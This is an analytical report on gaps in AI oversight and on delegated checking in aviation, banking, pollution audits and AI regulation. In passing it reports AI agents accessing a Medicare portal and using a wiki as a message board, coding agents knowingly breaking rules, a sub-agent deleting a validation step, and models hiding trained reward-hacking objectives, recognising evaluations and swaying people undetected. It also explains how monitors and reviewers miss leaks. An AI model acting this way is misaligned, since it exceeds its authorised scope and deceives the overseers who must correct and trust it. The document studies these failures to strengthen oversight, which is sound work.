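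### Information, instructions and ability

An overseer may fail because it isn't capable enough, lacks information, or doesn't know what to look for. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) separated these causes using an assistant that serves many customers. A customer asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant states one. A monitor reads the exchange and decides whether the detail belongs to someone else.

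If the assistant gives another customer's address, the exchange can look exactly like a correct one, and in that case no monitor that reads only the exchange can do better than chance, as in Proposition 1. But a 20-line program can detect the leak every time if the assistant gives a blood type as the delivery address.

Xu mixed the two kinds of leak in known proportions. Call the share of obvious leaks $\lambda$, and define a monitor's accuracy as the average of two rates, the share of leaks it blocks and the share of correct answers it approves. The best possible accuracy is then

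$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

Nine language models scored about 50% when there were no obvious leaks, the best possible score in that case. When all the leaks were obvious, they averaged 60.9% out of a possible 100%. More capable models were not clearly better, though with nine models Xu could have detected only a strong relationship. In a further test, telling the monitors to check whether the value was the right kind for the field raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

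The monitors needed more than an instruction to catch leaks that looked like correct answers. Xu asked them to imagine how the assistant would have responded if the other customer's data had been different, and to compare the two responses. They scored 50.4%, and the responses they imagined were right only 1.2% of the time. When Xu reran the request with different data and gave the monitors a rule for comparing the results, they scored 90%. They scored 68.2% when given the customer's true stored value without a rule. With both the value and a rule, all six models in that test scored 100%.

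So these monitors mostly needed one more piece of information and an instruction for using it, and neither had to come from a more capable or higher-ranking layer. This is good evidence that an outside reference helps, and weaker evidence that a larger frame does. However, the tasks were narrow, and someone already knew which comparison would expose the leak.

Choosing what to compare is difficult in a real system, because an AI model may word the same answer differently each time. When Xu's monitors compared only the requested field, they missed 98.6% of leaks that appeared elsewhere in the response. When they compared the whole response, they flagged 75.7% of harmless exchanges.

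Xu also describes a failure of oversight in the research itself. Two leading AI models had approved all 40 scenarios in an earlier version of the test. A simple statistical check then showed that in 25 of 28 comparable scenarios, the leaked value was the larger or later of the two, so a monitor could have guessed from that pattern. Correcting the fault invalidated three of Xu's findings. The check had far less general ability than the two models, but it found the fault because it measured the relevant pattern.

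### Overseers that make the same mistakes

A second overseer helps most when it doesn't miss the same faults as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. In a second dataset of 71 models, the figure was 60%, against 33% by chance.

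Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. But the more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after the researchers accounted for shared company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, comparing only models from different developers. A developer that replaces its monitor with a more capable one could therefore get a more accurate monitor whose errors more often match those of the model it oversees.

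Shared mistakes affect any arrangement in which one model grades another. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It also underrated more accurate models. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was right 51% of the time and the small Qwen model 41%.

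Panels of judges have the same weakness. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula converts a number of correlated votes, $k$, into the number of independent votes that would be worth as much:

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.39} \approx 2.2,$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, although independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. At the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

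A majority can also outvote a member that has the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Someone who looked up the relevant law could have identified the correct minority, while another model might just have voted with the wrong majority.

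Using judges from several companies may not do much to reduce shared errors. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) found that errors were substantially correlated within and between model families. After adjusting for capability and subject, it could not establish whether being in the same family affected the correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and another class of AI judge, including in the vendors' higher-tier products. Most of these tests use questions with known answers, so they don't show how often several overseers would miss the same change in an agent's goals.

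Differences between models can be useful even when the supervisor is less capable overall. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task, then used their answers to train larger ones. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above their supervisors' 79.2%. They gained more when they and their supervisors had made different mistakes, and they learned some things that even a larger model trained on the correct answers had missed. The supervisors' frames were different from the students' but not larger, and the students still improved.

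### Searching for a hidden objective

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the systems that score AI answers during training, and to conceal this. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, as *AuditBench* recounts. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers.

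This supports the larger-frame view if a larger frame means having more information. But there were only four teams, which may have differed in skill as well as access, and they all knew there was something to find. A developer checking an ordinary model doesn't know whether the model has a hidden objective, so the developer also has to decide when to stop looking.

*AuditBench* repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with an AI investigator in place of the human teams. The researchers planted one of 14 hidden behaviours in each of 56 models. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any was right.

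| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Summaries and transcripts from an automated audit | 30.9% |
| A helper model that generated varied openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Tools that read the model's internal activations did worse than the best tools that used only its text, though they helped with some models. None of the tools gave the investigator the training data, which Marks's successful teams had been able to use. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and protected the behaviour. The average success rate across the tools was 51.3% for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

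More information sometimes made the investigator worse. When it had the audit transcripts, it asked about a third as many questions of its own and spent many of them on false leads. In another case, the investigator was examining a model that cheated on programming tests. A tool showed it that the model's activations contained concepts related to the format of programming competitions, but the investigator didn't recognise what this meant and went on asking general questions about puzzles and code.

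The success rates also overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. An investigator that makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as successful, but a developer who didn't know the answer would still have to work out which guess was right. But the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and more capable models may make better use of the same tools.

### People as overseers

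A human overseer can make an AI system less accurate by overruling its correct decisions. Suppose a system is right in 95 cases out of 100, and a reviewer corrects three of its five mistakes but wrongly changes 5% of its correct decisions, or about five. Together they are right in about 93 cases, two fewer than the system alone.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved on both when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in tasks that involved decisions.

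This counts against any plan in which people correct systems more capable than they are. However, most of these experiments measured average accuracy, and a reviewer who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if the mistakes they prevent are far more serious than the ones they cause. The experiments also tested people using AI to help with separate decisions, rather than people supervising an agent through a long task.

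Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They draw on psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 account of the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to intervene. Repeated requests for permission also tire users until they approve without reading.

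In the cited research, experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In the example of the deleted validation step, a developer with both habits would have approved the change.

Poor oversight could then affect the agents, because developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever is easy to skim, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody has to intend this. It can happen whenever approval is a poor measure of whether someone examined the work.

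The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is uncertain. Some of the evidence is developers' own accounts of boredom and inattention, and some comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Most research on human oversight consists of artificial checking tasks or conceptual arguments, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Few studies could therefore show how an overseer's catch rate changes over months of real work.

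One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns documents for people to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that people must authorise partway through a long plan. This explains why agents are harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee them with training and better tools.

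Mitchell and colleagues' own proposals assume that people can improve. Reviewers would record a judgment before seeing the agent's, take breaks, rotate between tasks and regularly do the work without AI. Organisations would plant known errors and give reviewers who missed them rest or retraining. If organisations kept the results, they could also see whether reviewers' catch rates fell with time in the job, which would test the paper's main claim. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

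Companies also rely on human oversight when they argue that their models are safe. Google DeepMind argued that its models could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm, partly by assuming that people would oversee AI systems at least as well as they oversee employees. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that DeepMind asserted this without demonstrating it. In DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected.

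### Checks inside an AI company

Even capable overseers can fail if their information arrives late or comes from the system they are checking. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such problems in how AI companies use coding agents on their own software. The researchers, from the University of Oxford, the risk-management organisation SaferAI and elsewhere, applied three safety-analysis methods from other industries to a typical developer reconstructed from public documents.

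In this reconstruction, an employee gives the agent a task, the agent writes code, and a human reviewer decides whether to add the code to the company's software. A separate monitoring system examines the agent's session after it ends, so its warning may arrive after the reviewer has accepted the code.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* reports that OpenAI says it monitors about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with reviews arriving about 30 minutes later, and that people at Anthropic read roughly 30 summaries a week. Near-complete coverage helps people find patterns and undo changes, but it can't prevent an action that becomes irreversible within those 30 minutes.

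Agents can also change the standard that reviewers judge them by. They add code, tests and documentation to the company's software, which later agents read before writing more and reviewers use to judge what looks normal. If an agent tends to leave out validation steps, their absence will look normal after hundreds of accepted changes, and the tests that agents wrote may not check for them. The standard slowly follows the behaviour it is supposed to measure, much as the threshold did in Atarmla's self-adjusting monitor. A company could limit this by keeping some tests and examples that agents can't edit.

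Agents usually submit an explanation with their code. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even a careful reviewer who reads the explanation first will tend to check whether the code matches it and may not ask whether the explanation is right. Reading the code first, or recording a judgment before seeing the explanation, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would make the review more independent.

Several checks can weaken together because they depend on the same policies. One part of the company may set the agent's instructions, its permissions, the rules for code review and the thresholds for alerts. Under pressure to work faster, staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that have never found anything and leave review rules unchanged as the volume of code grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but all of them reduce the margin for error. A new model can also make the checks outdated as soon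 as it is deployed, because the company calibrated its monitoring to the old one.

The public documents in the analysis describe a role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit is complete, but no role that can restrict an agent by withdrawing that approval. Carlucci and colleagues note that such a role may exist inside companies without appearing in public documents.

They did not observe any of these problems at a real company. Their analysis shows how a sensible set of controls could fail, but not how often it does. It also assumes nobody is deliberately working around the controls, so it doesn't cover an agent that adapts to avoid detection.

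### Delays in real incidents

The people responsible took much longer than 30 minutes to learn of some failures in 2026. In June, OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, a US government health insurance program. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the public learned about agents on government websites later still. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a late-September press report on these agents and an earlier one about OpenAI agents that used a German wiki as a message board.

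OpenAI's 99.9% coverage figure describes its internal coding traffic, so it doesn't conflict with a two-month delay elsewhere. Coverage figures need a clear denominator because a company can monitor nearly every session of one kind and still miss what its agents do in another.

Anthropic and Google also disclosed breaches months after they happened. Late disclosure is weaker evidence of poor oversight than late discovery, because a company may have known about a breach for much of that time. But a public authority that relies on companies' reports can't respond until a company has both discovered a breach and decided to report it.

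An affected organisation may be better placed to notice an intrusion than the layer above the agent. The model-hosting company Hugging Face, which suffered an intrusion in July, has no authority over another company's agents. But any organisation in its position can examine its own systems' records, which don't depend on what the agents or their developer logged.

Finding out sooner would not have prevented every kind of failure. An agent may recognise that a system is outside its task and continue anyway, like the coding agents that knowingly broke their rules. Stopping such an agent requires a control that blocks the action.

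### Measuring how wide a gap an overseer can bridge

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. The paper distinguishes this gap from oversight capacity, because an organisation may have skilled reviewers and good tools but decide that using them takes too many resources. A useful measurement therefore has to cover what overseers do in ordinary work as well as what they can do in a test.

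Researchers could start by giving the same work, with known faults, to overseers of different ability. Some would see only the agent's record, some would also get an outside reference, and some would get instructions on what to compare. About 200 faults in each condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80% and 90%. If the outside reference closed most of the gap between weaker and more capable overseers, a more capable layer would be less necessary. If only the more capable overseers improved, the larger-frame view would have more support. Researchers would also need to count how often each overseer changed correct work.

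Tests of an overseer that reads an agent's written reasoning should also measure how well it judges the work without that reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that the overseer can succeed by looking only at the agent's answer, or by using reasoning that doesn't reflect how the agent reached that answer. The paper recommends that researchers report what the overseer could see, what they compared it with and where it failed.

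Two reviewers working separately can provide an estimate of how many unknown faults remain, which planted faults can't. Suppose one finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults, so the 30 on the second list are probably about half of the total, which would be 60. Together the reviewers found 50, leaving about 10. This method works only if the reviewers miss faults independently. Two copies of the same model might both find the same 30, which would suggest that none remained. Researchers would have to measure the correlation between reviewers before trusting the estimate.

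The most useful figure for a company would be the share of serious faults that overseers find while someone can still reverse the damage. An overseer that finds 95% of faults, but half of them too late, prevents less harm than one that finds 60% in time.

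## What happened where regulators let firms check themselves, and what AI rules do now

Most tests of overseers last hours or days, so they can't show whether checkers stay honest over years of commercial pressure. Regulators in other fields have longer experience with delegated checking. The US aviation regulator let an aircraft maker's employees approve parts of its designs, German supervisors let banks estimate the risk of their own loans, and the Indian state of Gujarat let factories hire the auditors who measured their pollution. In all three cases, public authorities kept the power to set standards but delegated much of the checking.

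### The 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliner designs in the United States. Under a programme that Congress mandated, it delegates part of this work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. Selected employees use the FAA's authority to approve parts of their own company's design.

The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. A Lion Air MAX crashed in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed less than five months later, killing 157, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and the software responded as Boeing had designed it to.

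Boeing designed the MCAS software for a high-speed manoeuvre, then adapted it during development to act at low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive one.

According to AIN (2019), the review concluded that the FAA was not involved enough, and did not know enough about what MCAS did, to assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. The Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA, found that the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

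The FAA therefore lacked information more than authority. It had the power to ground the 737 MAX, but after the first crash it required changes to the flight manual, and it did not ground the aircraft until three days after the second.

The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee that investigated the crashes, said of the aircraft that "it was compliant and not safe". When a manufacturer updates an old design, the process concentrates on the changed parts and the areas they affect. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their cumulative effects or the way systems and pilots interact. The same weakness appeared on a smaller scale when the sub-agent deleted a validation step.

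The employees who used the FAA's authority also worked for the company they were checking. The review found evidence that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of them, and the inspector general concluded that the programme's structure did not ensure their independence. The FAA lacked the staff to compensate for this. It had assigned too few specialists to the new design, as Insurance Journal (2019) reports, and engineers in its Boeing office struggled to handle both certification and oversight.

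The inquiries differed in emphasis. The House committee's majority staff blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of transparency, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (quoted in House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The international review panel took no position on whether delegation is desirable in general, but said that the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the FAA is adequately engaged (quoted in AVweb, *Review Panel*).

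The review's chairman, Christopher Hart, pointed out that one passenger had died on US airlines in more than ten years, and manufacturers' employees had done part of the certification work throughout that time. The crashes show how delegation can fail, but not that the FAA would have done better by doing all the work itself.

Congress later passed a law to reform the programme. But a company can also affect tests that the regulator runs itself. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that, during the work to return the aircraft to service, Boeing inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

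### German banks and their risk models

A bank's capital is the money its owners have at stake, and it absorbs losses when borrowers default. In 2007, Germany adopted international rules called Basel II. These rules let large banks use their own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting in the next year to calculate how much capital they needed, and lower estimates reduced that amount.

The safeguards looked strong. Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank had to show that it had used the model internally for at least three years. It then had to validate the model every year and adjust it if the estimates did not match actual defaults.

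In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied the 45 German banks that chose this approach. The banks switched one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank's estimates determined its capital for some loans but not others. Because many firms also borrowed from more than one bank, the researchers could compare two banks' estimates for the same firm in the same year, when only one of the banks would save capital with a lower estimate.

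Banks that stood to gain from a lower estimate of a firm's chance of default gave estimates 22–29% lower than other banks did. If another bank put the chance at 1%, such a bank would put it at between 0.71% and 0.78%. These estimates determined how much capital a bank had to hold, and for a typical borrower the lower figures cut that requirement by 12.5–17.5%, even though actual defaults were higher.

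| Loans by the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determined capital | Estimate did not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

If the rules had used actual default rates for the first group of loans, the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%. The minimum required for those loans was therefore only about 57% of what actual defaults implied.

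The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier. Banks with less spare capital, which had the most to gain, also reported lower estimates for the same firm.

Behn and colleagues do not allege fraud. When a portfolio switched to the new rules, the banks did not simply lower the estimates for existing borrowers. The bias was larger in loans they made after the reform than in loans from the year before. The researchers compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. The bias appeared in every year of the study, despite annual validations.

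The approved models were nevertheless better than the others at predicting which borrowers would default. They ranked borrowers well but underestimated the overall level of risk. The banks had the expertise that supervisors wanted to use, but a supervisor who tested only the ranking would have missed the underestimate. An AI developer's safety tests could go wrong in the same way if they correctly identified its most dangerous model but understated the danger of all its models.

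Supervisors also had a lot to check, since many banks had more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters. The bias was smaller for firms with a credit rating from an outside agency. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks were reluctant to underreport when supervisors had a figure to compare with. Only 0.1% of the firms had such a rating, so the evidence is thin, but the rating would have worked much like the second thermometer. The mismatch between required capital and losses was also worse where banks estimated more of the formula's inputs themselves. Basel III, the next version of the rules, limits that discretion.

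### The trial in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state's pollution regulator recertified auditors every two years, limited how long they could stay with one factory, and could disqualify them for false reports.

The prices suggested that something was wrong. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, would have cost about 40,000 rupees.

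Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 factories and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
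- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges', and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The same colleges repeated some measurements at factories under the old rules, without telling the auditors in advance. For dust from boilers, the auditors reported 7% of factories over the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'.

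Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%. Assuming auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, those under the old rules hid about 65% of the readings that broke the limit, compared with about 14% for those under the new rules.

The factories responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the drop at the dirtiest factories, which faced the harshest penalties. The penalties were credible because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the factories in the year before the trial.

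Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms only with itself, its reports were still more truthful under the new rules. The auditors therefore had the skill and equipment to measure pollution, but reported accurately only when the rules gave them a reason to.

The trial tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Some false reporting continued, and in each year roughly three in ten factories filed no audit. Two years is too short to show whether auditors and the colleges that rechecked them would eventually learn to cooperate.

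Accurate reports help only if the regulator also uses them. According to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016), manufacturers complained in court that the regulator did nothing with the audits, and in 2010 the Gujarat High Court ordered it to act on them. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its audit scheme, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The new guidelines also required someone to double-check the auditors' work.

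### Who picks, who pays, who rechecks

| Arrangement | Who picked the checker | Who paid | Who rechecked the results | Who could withdraw permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | Boeing, under FAA supervision | Boeing | FAA staff, who knew too little about MCAS | FAA |
| German banks | The bank | The bank | Supervisors, who reviewed the models | Supervisors |
| Gujarat, old rules | The factory | The factory | Almost nobody | Regulator |
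| Gujarat, trial | Chance | A common pool | Engineering colleges, for one reading in five | Regulator |

A public authority could withdraw permission in all four arrangements, including the three that went wrong. That power is necessary, but it doesn't explain why only the trial worked. Regulators can't use it until they find out that something is wrong.

Only the Gujarat trial routinely had people outside the firm repeat the measurements, with colleges taking new readings at the chimney. German supervisors examined how the banks' models worked, and the FAA relied heavily on Boeing's account of its own system. Both reviews started from the firm's description.

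The cases also differed in who chose the checkers and who paid them, so they can't show that rechecking matters most. Duflo and colleagues argue that these features depend on one another. An auditor who earns more but faces no rechecks can still take a bribe. If factories choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency attracts business even when someone rechecks some of the work. Assigning auditors at random achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring.

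Random rechecks are also much more likely to expose auditors who routinely falsify reports than those who do it once. Gujarat's rules let one audit team cover up to 15 factories a year. If each factory had an independent 20% chance of a recheck, a team that falsified all 15 reports would have about a 96% chance of having at least one of them rechecked. The chance would be 49% for a team that falsified three reports and 20% for a team that falsified one.

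Random rechecks would therefore suit an AI developer's claims about routine work, such as how many of its agents' logs it reviews. They would offer little protection against a single decision to release a dangerous model. That kind of decision, like any other irreversible action, needs an outside check beforehand.

The Boeing case also shows that a checker must hear about important changes as they happen. Approval of the early version of MCAS meant little once Boeing made the software more powerful. AI developers update their models often, so an outside evaluation can go out of date too.

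### The case for self-assessment

Regulators have sound reasons to let firms check themselves. A firm usually understands its product best, and the German banks' models show that a firm can have real expertise even when its results are biased. An agency that did all the checking itself would need to hire many of the same specialists and keep up with every new product.

Speed is another reason to delegate. Rost notes in a comparison of AI governance arrangements that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025. Workforce cuts of about 15% have since raised concerns about its capacity to review more. The FDA lets manufacturers agree a plan in advance that specifies which updates they may make themselves and which require a new review. This is bounded delegation, and Rost gives the FDA the highest rating for its ability to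 correct the systems it oversees. But after a device goes on sale, the FDA depends much more on manufacturers' own reports.

Independent checking also needs institutions that may not exist yet. By early 2025, a few months before the deadline, only three of the 27 EU countries had named both authorities that the EU's AI Act requires. Requiring outside approval before any AI product could be sold would have stopped sales in most of Europe, or led unprepared bodies to issue approvals.

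Cost is a weaker objection to rechecking self-assessments than to replacing them. In Gujarat, repeating the measurements at one factory in five would have added an average of only 9,000 rupees to the 45,000-rupee fee for each audit, even if each repeat had cost as much as a full audit. Developers' expertise is a reason to let them run their own tests, but not to let them choose who repeats those tests.

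The comparison with pollution fails where AI claims are harder to verify. Rost makes this point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, which some people propose as a model for governing AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and test for traces of uranium without being as capable as the state they inspect. AI evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't prove that it lacks one.

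Some of a developer's claims are much more like pollution readings. An outsider can check whether the developer ran the tests it reported, whether someone else gets the same results, and how long the developer took to review an alert. These checks would catch the kind of lie that Gujarat's auditors told, but they would not establish whether a model is safe.

Checks are also harder when a model can recognise a test. Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters properly just for the day. The colleges arrived unannounced, but a model that can detect evaluations might still recognise an unannounced one as a test. Rost cites research in which AI models detected evaluations with up to 80% accuracy.

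### How AI rules divide authority

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of most high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance. Rost notes that only biometric identification requires assessment by an independent body. National authorities can later order a system off the market if it breaks the rules.

For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, the Act gives the European Commission more direct powers. The developer evaluates the model first, but the Commission can then run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts to run one. It can also order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. Much as in the Gujarat trial, a public body can choose who rechecks the developer's work and act on the result, but the Act does not make these rechecks routine.

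An EU law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Britain's AI Security Institute is independent of AI developers but has no power over them. The government pays for it, so no developer is its customer, and its staff decide how to test models. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't demand changes to a model or block its release. If a company refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. Rost rates the arrangement as failing on the ability to correct AI systems. A proposed law could have made evaluation mandatory, but the British government's *Artificial intelligence update* (September 2026) listed no bill on the most advanced models.

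California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious safety incidents. Rost points out that the law gives the state no authority over whether a company may release a model. It gives officials information they might not otherwise get, though usually after something has gone wrong.

Two other California bills dealt with the people who do the checking. One of them, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. A certified developer would gain a defence against some lawsuits. If developers could choose and pay their own certifier, certifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's auditors had. The attorney general could revoke a certifier's designation, but that would help only if somebody rechecked the certifier's work.

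The other bill, AB 1405, proposed that AI auditors register with a state agency, which would also accept reports of misconduct. Gujarat's old system already had certified auditors and penalties for false reports. A register can exclude auditors after someone exposes their misconduct, but it doesn't change who hires them.

### What companies have promised

AI companies also make commitments that no law requires. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar documents. Rost gives these voluntary commitments the lowest ratings in his comparison, because the companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. He acknowledges that the companies have built more safety infrastructure than any law required, and that several have delayed or restricted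 releases after their own tests.

The companies can also revise the standard. When Anthropic changed its policy in May 2025, outside observers said several of the changes weakened it, and no outside body could demand a justification. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that, under the new version, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

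A company can defend such a change by arguing that if it stops alone, a less careful competitor may take the lead, and the pause may then make nobody safer. But the company that benefits from continuing also decides whether this argument is good enough. An outside auditor could confirm that Anthropic had followed the new policy perfectly, but that audit would not cover the pledge Anthropic had removed.

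On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Its value will depend largely on who selects and pays the auditors, what standard they apply and whether anyone repeats their work. If each company hires its own auditor, the accord will resemble Gujarat's arrangement before the trial, except that there will be no regulator with the power to cut off a company's electricity.

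Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to doing this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, the news agency ANI reported in September 2026. Embedded evaluators could learn about changes while the developer is still making them, which the FAA failed to do with MCAS. They might also see how a model behaves in ordinary work, which looks less like a test.

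But Boeing's delegated staff also worked inside the company, and their closeness to the work did not protect them from pressure. Embedded evaluators would be in a stronger position if someone else employed them, the company could not remove them for an unwelcome finding, and they could report to a public authority without the company's permission. A pledge alone does not guarantee these conditions, because the company can withdraw it.

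The table shows how these arrangements divided authority in early October 2026. It omits SB 813 and AB 1405 because the descriptions above cover those bills as introduced.

| Arrangement | Does the developer decide when to act? | Does it check itself? | Does it set the standard? | Outside reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rules for AI devices | Only within limits that the FDA has approved | Mostly after release | No | FDA review before sale, reports of harm |
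| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems (duties postponed) | Yes, after declaring that it complies | Yes | No | Inspections by national authorities |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, unless the Commission intervenes | Yes, at first | In part, by working out how to meet its legal duties | Evaluations by the Commission or its experts |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes, alongside the institute | Yes | The institute's tests, if the developer gives access |
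| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Mostly | None before release; incident reports go to the state |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | None that an outside body can impose |
| White House accord | Yes | Yes, with an external auditor | Mostly | The auditor's findings |
| Embedded evaluators | Yes | Yes, alongside the evaluators | Yes | What the evaluators see inside the company |

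Most of the newer American arrangements add an outside reference but leave the developer with all three kinds of authority. An outside reference can still change behaviour, because a company may not want an auditor to record that it ignored a warning. But in Gujarat, factories cut their emissions when accurate reports reached a regulator that could punish them, so the trial is not evidence that accurate reports would have had the same effect if the factories could have ignored them.

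Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial and hundreds of factories, so an auditor could lose one client and stay in business. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so an evaluator that offended one of them could lose a large share of its work. A common fund would reduce that pressure, but evaluators would still need access to the models, which the companies could refuse under a voluntary arrangement.
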